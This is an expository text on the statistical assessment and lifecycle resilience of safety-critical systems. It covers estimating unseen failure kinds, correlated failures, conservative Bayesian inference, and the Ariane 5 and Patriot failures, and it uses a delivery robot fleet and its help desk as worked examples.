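Rare kinds of surprise can be numerous and still account for only a small share of all surprises. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A single fault that causes a failure every five years produces as many failures as 1,000 of these. A developer therefore needs to know what share of all surprises comes from unseen kinds, and can estimate it without knowing how many kinds there are.

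### Estimating the chance of a new kind

The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations whose kind has been seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. In the varied city, about 99 of the 100 surprises are of kinds seen once, so the next surprise has about a 99% chance of being new. In the uniform city, almost certainly no kind has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero.

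To see why this works, take a kind that makes up a share q of all surprises. The chance that it is missing from N observed surprises is (1 − q)ᴺ, so it contributes q(1 − q)ᴺ to the expected share of surprises whose kind is still unseen. The chance that it appears exactly once is Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing this by N gives q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, which is almost the same. This is true of every kind, common or rare, so the totals are almost the same too.

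Suppose the delivery robots make a million trips and call for help 200 times. The staff sort the calls by type and find 30 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next call will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. If the makers fix every type they have seen, calls should fall from one in 5,000 trips to about one in 33,000. They could check the estimate by running more trips with the same software.

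The answer depends on how the staff sort the calls. If they file each blocked crossing under its street name, almost every call is a kind of its own, but if they file everything under "obstacle", none is. The estimate measures how often new kinds will occur, not how dangerous they will be. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning and extends it to include conditions that a system has met too few times. None of this predicts changes such as new kerbs, because both the estimate and the 3/n rule assume that the city will be the same for the next million trips as it was for the last.

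### Failures that come in runs

Both calculations also assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens without that assumption. In their model, a system fails on a share x of all demands, and after one failure the next demand also fails with probability λ. The chance of n successes in a row is

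(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, a failure has no effect on the next trial, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures come in runs, with long failure-free periods between them.

A robot that fails on one trip in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trips without a failure, which matches the 3/n rule. If λ is 0.9, its failures come in runs of about 10, perhaps because a dirty lens stays dirty until somebody cleans it. The average failure rate is the same, but the chance of no failures in 3,000 trips rises to 74%, so those trips provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. In the extreme case, where λ is 1, a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

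Salako and Zhao then calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor with a small doubt about independence could justify. As successes accumulate, this confidence rises, then eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without recorded failures could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking program misses failures. The fall is a worst case, and an assessor can avoid it by finding evidence against the other two explanations. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found the same rise and fall for software that monitors a self-driving car, where a spell of easy driving conditions can produce a long run of successes. They also found that when a log omits the type of each failure, such as needless braking or a missed hazard, even a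 cautious method can produce a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

### A thousand robots with the same software

Salako and Zhao's model covers successive demands on one system, but similar reasoning applies to machines that work side by side. A fleet collects trips quickly, but these are not independent trials. If the robots run the same software, they share its faults, and a condition that makes one fail will probably make the others fail when they meet it.

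Suppose 1,000 robots each make 10 trips a day for five days and complete all 50,000. The 3/n rule gives a limit of one failure in about 17,000 trips. But the software has a flaw that makes every robot fail in snow, and snow falls on one day in 50, so the true failure rate is one trip in 50. Five days have a 90% chance of being free of snow, so a flawless record was likely. Because all the robots share the same weather, the test amounts to only five trials for this flaw, one for each day. With n at 5, the exact formula gives a limit of failure on 45% of days.

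Shared faults also change how a given failure rate affects the staff. If 1,000 robots each break down on one day in 1,000, independently of each other, the staff deal with about one breakdown a day. If a shared fault stops all the robots on the same day, the average rate is the same, but the staff have 999 quiet days and then 1,000 breakdowns at once.

The makers can get better evidence from the same number of trips by spreading them over more seasons, districts and cities. They should count both the fleet's trips and the separate snowfalls or street layouts it has driven in.

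### Chosen scenarios and simulation

In scenario-based testing, engineers create conditions such as snow on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur. This can be far more efficient than ordinary driving, provided the tester knows how often each scenario occurs in service. Suppose heavy rain at night affects 1% of robot trips, and the robot fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated trips in those conditions. Multiplying that 2% failure rate by 1% gives one such failure in every 5,000 trips overall. Testers would need about 100,000 ordinary trips to see 20 of them.

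Without those frequencies, the results can't give a failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a developer can cover every scenario on a list and still not know the remaining risk. They found that neither scenario testing nor ordinary driving is always better. Scenario tests may uncover many faults that rarely matter, while ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures in service.

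Simulated failures may also differ from real ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that current driving models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates even when fitted to real data, largely because they represent rare behaviour poorly. Chen and colleagues propose a formula with one or two parameters that describes rare behaviour better. It should make simulated drivers more realistic in the situations that matter most for safety, but it can't add conditions that nobody has listed, such as the new kerbs.

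Under ISO 21448, developers evaluate the risk from known scenarios directly, and they must show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. Scenario testing can therefore greatly shorten the evaluation of known scenarios, but assessing the risk from unknown ones still requires a large sample of real driving.

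### Starting from what the assessor already believes

The 3/n rule does not account for what an assessor knows before the test. Bayesian methods use that knowledge by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate and updating these probabilities as results come in. With very few failures, though, the estimate depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few assessors could justify one for every possible rate.

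In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim. In this example, it assigns the other 10% to the possibility that the car is slightly worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

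The assessor thus starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The very safe car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths over 69 million miles, and the barely unacceptable one has a 47% chance. A clean record over that distance therefore roughly doubles the odds, to about 19 to 1. Kalra and Paddock's method required 275 million miles for the same claim. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

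The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, so the argument depends on how well that figure is justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that it could be based on a simple safety subsystem that has no learned components and that engineers can check by established methods. Heavy-tail arguments are a reason for caution, because an assessor's confidence may be based on a list of known hazards.

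### Does the evidence survive a software update?

Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles and its makers then replace the software, expecting the new version to be at least as safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how many more miles without a death the new version would need, depending on how confident the assessor is that the makers are right.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
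|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs more miles than the old version did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor began with 90% confidence in the old version's safety, but has only the comparison to go on for the new one. Driving the old version further reduces the miles needed up to a point, then increases them, because the closer the old version looks to perfect, the harder it is to dismiss the possibility that the new one is less safe.

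The 2021 paper *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* is more sceptical. It requires some road testing for each version and says that carrying data over between versions of learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough how those components work. Engineers can often show which behaviour is affected by changing one line of conventional code, but retraining a neural network may alter its response to almost any input.

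More recent work has made progress on changed surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer in the same city, with its software unchanged. In their illustrative example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no worse. Given that confidence, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios, those winter results raise the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, and more winter driving adds very little. The car in this example is moving to easier conditions. An assessor would have much less reason to believe that the new conditions were no worse if the car moved from summer to winter.

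Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates, although they cite studies from 2022 and 2024 that extend the conservative method to vehicles that have changed. A developer can use weather records to support a claim that summer is easier than winter, but has no equally simple record to show that a retrained network is no worse than its predecessor.

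Salako and Muhammad also describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer deploys cautiously at first and expands as safe operation raises confidence in the next stretch of driving. This limits the harm from a fault that testing missed. But if the developer updates the software every few weeks, each version may drive only a small part of the required distance before the next one replaces it.

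## How do a system and its operating conditions change over its life?

When the delivery robot's makers replace its software, they know they have changed something and can decide which tests to repeat. Many other changes happen without anyone deciding what to retest. The city rebuilds its kerbs, customers order heavier goods, and the remote staff find quicker ways to handle calls. Any of these can make a design assumption false even though the robot stays the same.

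The table follows the robot through its life cycle, with one assumption at each stage that can expire.

| Stage | What changes | An assumption that can expire |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The city and its shops, while the makers are still writing | Customers will order light groceries |
| Design | Engineers turn requirements into fixed limits on memory, range and load | Nobody will need more than the limits allow |
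| Integration | Parts from suppliers and older robots begin to depend on each other | A part that worked in the old robot will work in the new one |
| First use | Customers and passers-by replace trained testers | People will treat the robot as the manual describes |
| Expansion | More robots, districts and kinds of goods | The new district resembles the old one |
| Updates | Software, maps and sensors change at different times | The parts that nobody touched will behave as before |
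| Ageing | Motors wear, suppliers close and experienced staff leave | Spare parts and knowledge will stay available |
| Retirement | The makers withdraw old robots and services one by one | Nothing else depends on them |

The stages overlap, since a fleet may be expanding in one city while it ages in another. Two well-documented failures show how assumptions made in early stages can persist into later ones.

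### Requirements, design and integration: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a software function that the rocket did not need.

The function belonged to the inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 had two, practically identical in design to those on Ariane 4. Before launch, the function aligns a unit by finding the vertical and true north. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, because a hold in the last seconds of the countdown would otherwise have meant 45 minutes or more of realignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project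 kept it "for commonality reasons". The function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although its results were meaningless by then.

Ariane 5's two inertial reference units reused alignment software from Ariane 4 that ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off. One of the software's variables grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this variable from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's horizontal velocity never became high enough in those 40 seconds to reach the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as quickly, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after this kind of software error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later because both ran the same software.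 The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had chances to catch the error at three stages. At the requirements stage, the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. At the design stage, engineers found seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. At integration, the simulations of the complete flight used software in place of the real units. The original plan had included the real units, but the project dropped them in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated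 signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault.

The rule about shutting down was also based on the assumption that failures would be random hardware failures. A backup unit protects well against these because two identical units seldom break at the same moment, but it does not protect against a design error that both units share.

### First use and expansion: the Patriot at Dhahran

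The US Army originally intended the Patriot air defence system for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Each battery would have moved after a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War of 1991, the Army used Patriots against Scud missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound, and placed them in permanent positions, where they ran for longer. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains how the longer running times led to a fatal failure.

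When the radar detects what may be a Scud, the Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes only the radar signals from that area, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's velocity and the time. The system's clock counts tenths of a second from start-up as a whole number, so the computer has to convert the count into seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 article, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). After T seconds of running, the converted time is therefore short by

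e = T · 2⁻²⁰.

For 100 hours (360,000 seconds), e is 0.3433 seconds. GAO reports the same figure and the resulting shift of the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours, and the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift is proportional to running time, so it reaches 50% after 20 hours. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to engage an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

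The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it gave no time limit because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have kept the error small by restarting the system every few hours, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. They needed to know how long they could safely run the system, which anyone at the project office could have calculated from the Israeli data with one multiplication.

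American commanders had also declined to attach portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did attach them, so the first measurements of the fault came from Israel. Skeel notes that critics seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so even a correctly placed range gate might not have saved the barracks.

### Updates and the complexity spiral

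Skeel also noticed a puzzle in the official explanation. Tracking should depend on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since start-up. If the pulses are one second apart and the computer shortens both pulse times in the same proportion, the interval is wrong by about a millionth of a second, even after 100 hours.

Skeel argued that the Army had turned a harmless timing error into a fatal one by improving only part of the software. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error that had built up since start-up no longer cancelled. Skeel attributed this account to "further inquiries" without naming a source, and the GAO report does not mention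 the subroutine.

Alderson and Doyle call this general pattern a complexity spiral. Designers respond to a fragility by adding a mechanism. The system becomes more robust, and its owners use it in more demanding ways. The new uses expose it to new disturbances, and the added mechanism has faults of its own, so the designers add another mechanism. The delivery robot's makers, for example, might let remote staff override the monitor that halted the fleet at the new kerbs. Tired staff could then override a correct halt, so the makers might require a second person to confirm each override. That person would become a bottleneck the next time every robot calls at once.

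Alderson and Doyle do not measure how often fixes cause new failures. Designers can sometimes break this cycle by removing something. For example, the first recommendation after the Ariane 5 failure was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off.

### Lehman's laws of software evolution

Researchers have tested one part of this picture, the growth of software, on a large scale. Meir Lehman began studying IBM's programming process in 1968 and later proposed eight "laws of software evolution". They apply to what he called E-type programs, which solve real-world problems. In his account, designers build assumptions about the world into such programs. Some of these assumptions become false because the world changes independently of the program, and others because people install and use it.

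Lehman's original evidence came from about 26 releases of OS/360, an IBM operating system. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, added a financial transaction system from the company Logica, which grew from 977 modules to 2,699 over 21 selected releases. They concluded only that the new data did not contradict the laws. Independent researchers then studied open-source programs, whose full history anyone can inspect. Herraiz (2013) reviewed nine of the main studies and found mixed results for the four laws most relevant here.

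| Law | Content | Result in the nine studies |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | Developers must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less satisfactory | Confirmed in all nine |
| Continuing growth | They must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied | Confirmed in all nine |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless somebody works to reduce it | Confirmed in one, at least partly contradicted in eight |
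| Declining quality | Quality appears to fall unless developers maintain and adapt the program | Confirmed in one, contradicted in three, not assessed in five |

Whether the result for complexity counts against the complexity spiral depends on the measure. In Linux, average complexity fell because developers kept adding many small, simple functions. A program can have simpler pieces and still be harder to understand as a whole. The law is also difficult to refute, since a fall in complexity might only mean that somebody worked to reduce it.

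In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) studied 705 releases of nine programs and confirmed only two laws for all nine, continuing change and continuing growth. But they deliberately chose programs that developers were still actively maintaining, so some change was certain. Studies of this type show that surviving software changes, but not that software left alone becomes unsatisfactory, which is the part of the law of continuing change that a robot maker would most want to know about. Ariane 5 and the Patriot are evidence for that part, but they are only two cases, and people know about them because they failed.

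Neamtiu and colleagues also found that developers changed the code inside functions at least ten times as often as the interfaces that other code uses to call them. Engineers who integrate a supplier's part usually check the interface, so a new camera module that reports kerb heights in the same format as the old one will pass that check even if it is less accurate in low sun.

### How the work around the machine shifts

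The people who run a system also change it, often without altering any equipment. In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described their work as taking place inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they can accept beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest of the three to see. Rasmussen called this movement migration, and later writers usually call it drift.

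Drift continues because most shortcuts succeed. The delivery company's rules might require remote staff to check two camera views before sending a robot across a road. On a busy day somebody checks only one, and nothing goes wrong. If the shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 crossings, a worker has a 90% chance of using it 100 times without an accident. By then the shortcut feels like the normal procedure, and new staff learn it from colleagues.

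Rasmussen drew on investigations of major accidents, including the Bhopal chemical leak and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. *Engineering Resilient Complex Systems* (Punzo, Tewari et al., 2020) discusses two more, the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Before the Challenger accident, engineers knew that cold could make the booster seals fail, but earlier launches in cold weather made the risk seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Foam had also come off on earlier missions before it destroyed Columbia, and NASA had classified it as an "accepted risk" for the shuttle flight just before Columbia's last.

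All of these cases ended in disaster, and investigators who know where the boundary was can easily pick out the steps that led to it. Inquiries seldom examine organisations that took similar shortcuts without an accident, so these cases cannot show how often drift ends badly. Some shortcuts are better than the procedures they replace.

Woods has proposed two laws that help explain why managers may not notice the loss of margin. Under the law of stretched systems, people use any improvement to get more work out of a system, until it is again running near its capacity. Suppose one remote worker looks after 20 robots, each robot calls once every two hours, and each call takes three minutes. The worker is busy for 30 minutes an hour. A software update then halves the number of calls, and the company gives each worker 40 robots. The worker is still busy for 30 minutes an hour, so nothing seems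 to have changed. But when the new kerbs make every robot call within the same hour, the worker faces two hours of calls, twice as many as before the update.

According to the law of fluency, people who are good at their work make it look easier than it is. The remote staff may know which crossings cause trouble on market days and steer robots away before they get stuck. A manager who sees few stuck robots may conclude that the staff have little to do and cut some of their jobs. In the short video *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods treats such adaptations as critical to a system's functioning but warns that they can make it more brittle later if nobody manages them.

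Both laws generalise from observations of people at work. They have no equation and don't predict how quickly an organisation will use up its spare capacity. A company can also break the pattern by keeping 20 robots per worker after the update, but it then has to pay for time that looks idle on an ordinary day.

### Distribution shift and feedback from users

In a learned system, the training data is another source of expired assumptions. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data the system receives in use. It can arise when the system enters a new place, such as when a robotaxi company expands to a new city, or when a place where it already operates changes.

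In the simplest kind of shift, familiar conditions become more or less common. The delivery robot's 98.65% success rate assumed that 70% of its trips were dry. If a wet year cuts that share to 50%, with 35% of trips in light rain and 15% in the heaviest listed rain, and the success rate in each condition stays the same, the overall rate is

0.50 × 0.995 + 0.35 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 97.55%.

Failures rise by about 80%, although the robot performs as well as before in each kind of weather. The makers can correct for this if they know the new share of each kind of weather.

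The meaning of a system's data can change even when the data look the same. Suppose a robot has learned that a yellow line along a kerb marks a ramp, and the city then starts to paint yellow lines on full-height kerbs. The camera images look familiar, but the robot should now respond to them differently. Developers usually test a learned system on examples held back from its training data. Those examples come from the same streets before the repainting, so the robot will still score well on them.

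Distribution shift can cause failures because of how these systems learn, but the makers of a particular system have to measure how much performance it loses in the new conditions.

The robot can also cause the shift. Punzo and colleagues give transport infrastructure as an example, because a new line does more than connect existing places. It also shapes where people live and how they commute. With a learned system, such effects can enter the next round of training. Let p be the share of passers-by that the robot expects to step aside for it. A robot that expects more people to step aside drives more boldly, and then more of them do. With invented numbers, the actual share might be

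0.3 + 0.5p.

Suppose a robot expects 80% of people to step aside, but only 70% do. After retraining on that figure, it drives less boldly and 65% step aside. After the next round, 62.5% do, and the expected and actual shares eventually settle at 60%. Retraining works here because the actual share changes by only 0.5 points for every point the expected share changes. If it changed by more than 1 point, each round of retraining would widen the gap between the two shares, until almost everybody or almost nobody stepped aside.

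Feedback can also remove evidence. If the route planner learns to avoid a crossing after several failures there, later logs will contain no trips across it. Even if the city repairs the crossing the following month, the next version of the planner will still avoid it, because it learns from logs whose last records of the crossing are failures.

### Ageing and retirement

Wear is the most familiar part of ageing, and engineers can often predict it from tests, but the loss of knowledge about a system is harder to plan for. The Patriot's computer had a 1970s design, and its software in 1991 was about 20 years old and written in assembly language, which is difficult for later programmers to read. On Ariane 5, the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected did not appear in the source code, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the large volume of project documents had in effect hidden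 the decision from outside reviewers. Successors to the people who made such a decision can see that the software works but may not know why the decision was safe.

Lehman's first law originally covered retirement too. In the 1974 version, according to Herraiz's history of the laws, developers keep changing a program until replacing it becomes cheaper. In practice, they often retire a system in pieces. The makers of the delivery robot might switch off an old map service because the current robots no longer use it, then discover that the repair workshop still needs it to calibrate wheels.

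The opposite mistake is to drop a requirement but keep the components that served it. Ariane 5, for example, kept an alignment function that it no longer required. Leaving the function in place seemed cautious, since it had worked well for years and changing the software might have introduced a new error.

### What does this add to ordinary change control?

Punzo and colleagues argue that engineers cannot establish resilience by testing a system in isolation with a limited set of inputs chosen in advance. Such tests don't capture how a system and its surroundings keep changing together while its owners add new technology to old. They propose a cycle called the resilience wheel, which runs from normal operation through the first signs of trouble, the emergency and the restoration of service to a long period of learning. This period gradually becomes the normal operation before the next disruption.

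Most engineering organisations manage change through change control. They record the approved version of each part, and nobody may alter a part until reviewers have considered the effects. This works well when the part itself changes. For example, a strict reviewer might have asked whether the Patriot's new subroutine was used everywhere it was needed.

The software error on Ariane 5 was in a component that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 and chosen not to change, so a procedure covering only software modifications would not have led anyone to review it. Likewise, nobody at Dhahran had to file a request before leaving a Patriot missile battery switched on for four days.

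Punzo and colleagues are therefore right that checking parts and modifications is not enough, but it is less clear that engineers need a new framework. In 1996 the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board had already recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also recommended putting all critical software under change control and including the rocket's trajectory in the specifications and test requirements. These steps extend the ordinary procedure and would probably have caught the Ariane 5 error.

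The resilience wheel adds attention to events outside the project and to learning that has to continue for years. After the Challenger accident, NASA changed its management and safety rules, but according to Punzo and colleagues it concentrated on the technical causes and did not remove some of the organisational causes that Vaughan had identified. Change control would not have revealed these remaining causes, because it deals with equipment and documents. The wheel is still untested. Punzo and colleagues say that a full validation would have to compare systems that use it with systems that don't, which they leave outside the scope of their paper.

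Engineers also can't use the wheel to decide which of the many changes in the outside world to watch. A written assumption is more useful for that, because someone can measure whether it still holds. If the Patriot's designers had listed "runs for only a few hours at a time" as a condition of use, the system could have used its own clock to warn the crew at Dhahran on the first day.

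## Why do some systems collapse at their limits while others stretch?

Engineers can list many of a system's assumptions and check whether they still hold, but they will miss some. When a missed assumption becomes false, the outcome depends on what the system can still do. An emergency department may stretch to treat a surge in casualties, while a robot fleet may halt at new kerbs. Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, published in 2018, tries to explain the difference. It consists of ten statements about "units", which are anything that can adjust its own behaviour, from a living cell to a person, a team or a company. He calls the statements proto-theorems, and nobody has yet proved them formally.

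### Finite resources and continuing change

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Both assumptions sound obvious, but according to Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, designers often forget them. They believe they will build the system right next time, but they will again be short of time and staff, and the system will again change in ways they could not predict.

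In an earlier online course, Woods also listed a third property, that surprise is fundamental. Surfing Complexity treats this as a consequence of the other two, since designers can prepare for only some conditions and conditions keep changing. But this follows only if conditions eventually change beyond what the designers prepared for. An office lift carries different passengers every day, yet it may be retired without ever meeting a condition its designers hadn't allowed for. Surprise is much more likely for a machine that works for years on public streets, though its makers can't predict from the other two properties how soon it will come.

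Woods wanted to explain sustained adaptability. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) describes his contrast between systems that adapt again and again and systems that fit their surroundings at first but collapse when some feature of those surroundings changes. He set six requirements for any theory of sustained adaptability. One is that the theory must offer a unit a positive means of adjusting how it adapts, not just list reasons why systems fail.

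### A help desk at two-thirds of its capacity

An invented help desk illustrates the ten statements. A company runs 20,000 delivery robots, which send 500 requests an hour to 25 operators. Each operator can handle 30 requests an hour, so the desk can handle 750 and runs at 67% of that limit. Its room for another 250 requests an hour is part of its capacity for manoeuvre, the range of responses it still has for coming demands. Off-duty staff whom the supervisor can call are another part. Saturation occurs when current demands have used up all of the desk's capacity for manoeuvre.

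| Group | Statement, in brief | At the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Managing saturation | 1. Every unit has a limited capacity for manoeuvre | 25 operators answer at most 750 requests an hour |
| | 2. Events beyond the limits will keep occurring | The city rebuilds its kerbs |
| | 3. Every unit needs some way to extend its capacity as it nears saturation | The supervisor can call off-duty staff |
| Networks of units | 4. No unit has enough capacity on its own | Only the workshop can collect a robot with a flat battery |
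| | 5. Neighbours can extend or shrink a unit's capacity | The workshop can lend staff, or pass its own calls to the desk |
| | 6. Other units' goals put pressure on a unit and change its trade-offs | Sales promises faster delivery, so operators check each crossing less carefully |
| Outmanoeuvring constraints | 7. A unit performs differently near saturation, and needs a separate kind of capacity there | Operators who are quick at routine requests may be slow at a new kind |
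| | 8. Every unit has a local position, and no position is best | Operators see camera views, and mechanics see worn wheels |
| | 9. Every viewpoint hides something, but units can compare viewpoints | Together, the views and the wheels point to the kerbs |
| | 10. Units misjudge their own and others' capacity unless they keep checking | The supervisor expects reserves in ten minutes, but they take thirty |

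The statements about saturation depend heavily on time. Suppose requests climb steadily from 500 to 5,000 an hour over one hour. The desk saturates after three minutes and twenty seconds, even though its margin looks generous on an ordinary day. Doubling the staff to 50 would add ten minutes. If reserves need half an hour to log in and the supervisor calls them at the first rise in requests, about 440 robots are waiting when they start work. If the supervisor waits until ten minutes after saturation to be sure the surge is real, about 1,000 are waiting.

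The seventh statement is about money as much as time. Woods distinguishes base capacity, which a unit uses in ordinary conditions, from extended capacity, which it needs near saturation. Spending on one leaves less for the other. Managers usually try to get the same results from fewer resources in ordinary conditions, while the aim near saturation is to get more from whatever resources are available.

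Cutting the desk from 25 operators to 17 would leave enough capacity to meet average demand, at 510 requests an hour, but waits would be much longer. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of about half a second with 25 operators, 12 seconds with 20, a minute with 18, and more than five minutes with 17. A manager who removed one operator a month would see almost no harm for the first five months. By the eighth month, the desk would have a spare capacity of only ten requests an hour, and a slightly busy afternoon would saturate it.

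### Three patterns of breakdown

Woods and Branlat describe three basic ways in which adaptive systems fail, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. In the first, which they call decompensation, problems grow and spread faster than the system can decide on responses and carry them out, so it falls behind and eventually exhausts its capacity to respond.

Decompensation usually has two phases. At first the system compensates so well that outsiders see nothing wrong. Then it runs out of responses, and performance collapses. In the gradual surge above, operators answer nearly every request promptly for the first three minutes, so a manager who watches only waiting times gets almost no warning. According to Woods (2019), a fire commander who waits until the need is certain before requesting more crews has waited too long. Commanders therefore keep a tactical reserve for the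 next surprise and try to avoid "all hands" situations, in which every crew is busy.

Groups can also work at cross-purposes without anyone being careless or selfish, when each does its own job sensibly but makes another's harder. Fire crews with hoses on opposite sides of a building can endanger each other, or one crew can cut off another's escape route. At the robot company, the workshop might shorten its queue by refusing to collect any robot that an operator has not restarted three times. The workshop's figures improve, but each of those robots now takes up three times as much of an operator's time.

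The third pattern is getting stuck in outdated behaviour, when a system keeps using a method that worked for years after the conditions that made it work have gone. For example, operators might have a script for making a stuck robot wait a minute and try the crossing again. This is useful when a parked van is blocking the ramp, but useless when the city has removed the ramp. Woods counts the loss of the shuttle Columbia as an example of this pattern.

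Woods matches each pattern with a skill that reduces the risk. Anticipation helps prevent falling behind, synchronising different roles and levels helps prevent work at cross-purposes, and learning before a failure forces it helps keep methods from becoming outdated. The patterns can also reinforce each other. Operators who follow the old script generate repeat requests, which push the desk towards saturation, and when the desk is saturated they have no time to ask the mechanics what has changed.

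### Reserves, ranking or more freedom for the robots?

Now suppose requests suddenly jump to 5,000 an hour for two hours, as they might when a whole city loses its traffic lights, and as happened on some scale to a robotaxi service in a San Francisco power cut. The operators answer 750 an hour, so 4,250 an hour go unanswered, and 8,500 robots are waiting when the surge ends. Clearing that backlog with the desk's spare capacity of 250 requests an hour takes 34 hours, and many batteries would run out long before then.

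Reserves shorten the recovery much more than they reduce the pile-up. If 25 reserves start work after an hour, the desk can answer 1,500 requests an hour from then on. The peak falls only from 8,500 waiting robots to 7,750, but once demand returns to normal, the larger team can answer 1,000 more requests an hour than arrive, so it clears the queue in under eight hours. To keep up with the surge itself, the company would need 167 operators at their desks when it began.

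Ranking requests by urgency leaves just as many robots waiting but changes which ones wait. Suppose one request in ten is urgent because the robot has stopped in a road. If operators start the surge with an empty queue and answer requests in order of arrival, they reach only 15% of the first hour's requests and leave about 425 of that hour's 500 urgent robots waiting. If they take urgent requests first, they can answer all 500 and 250 others.

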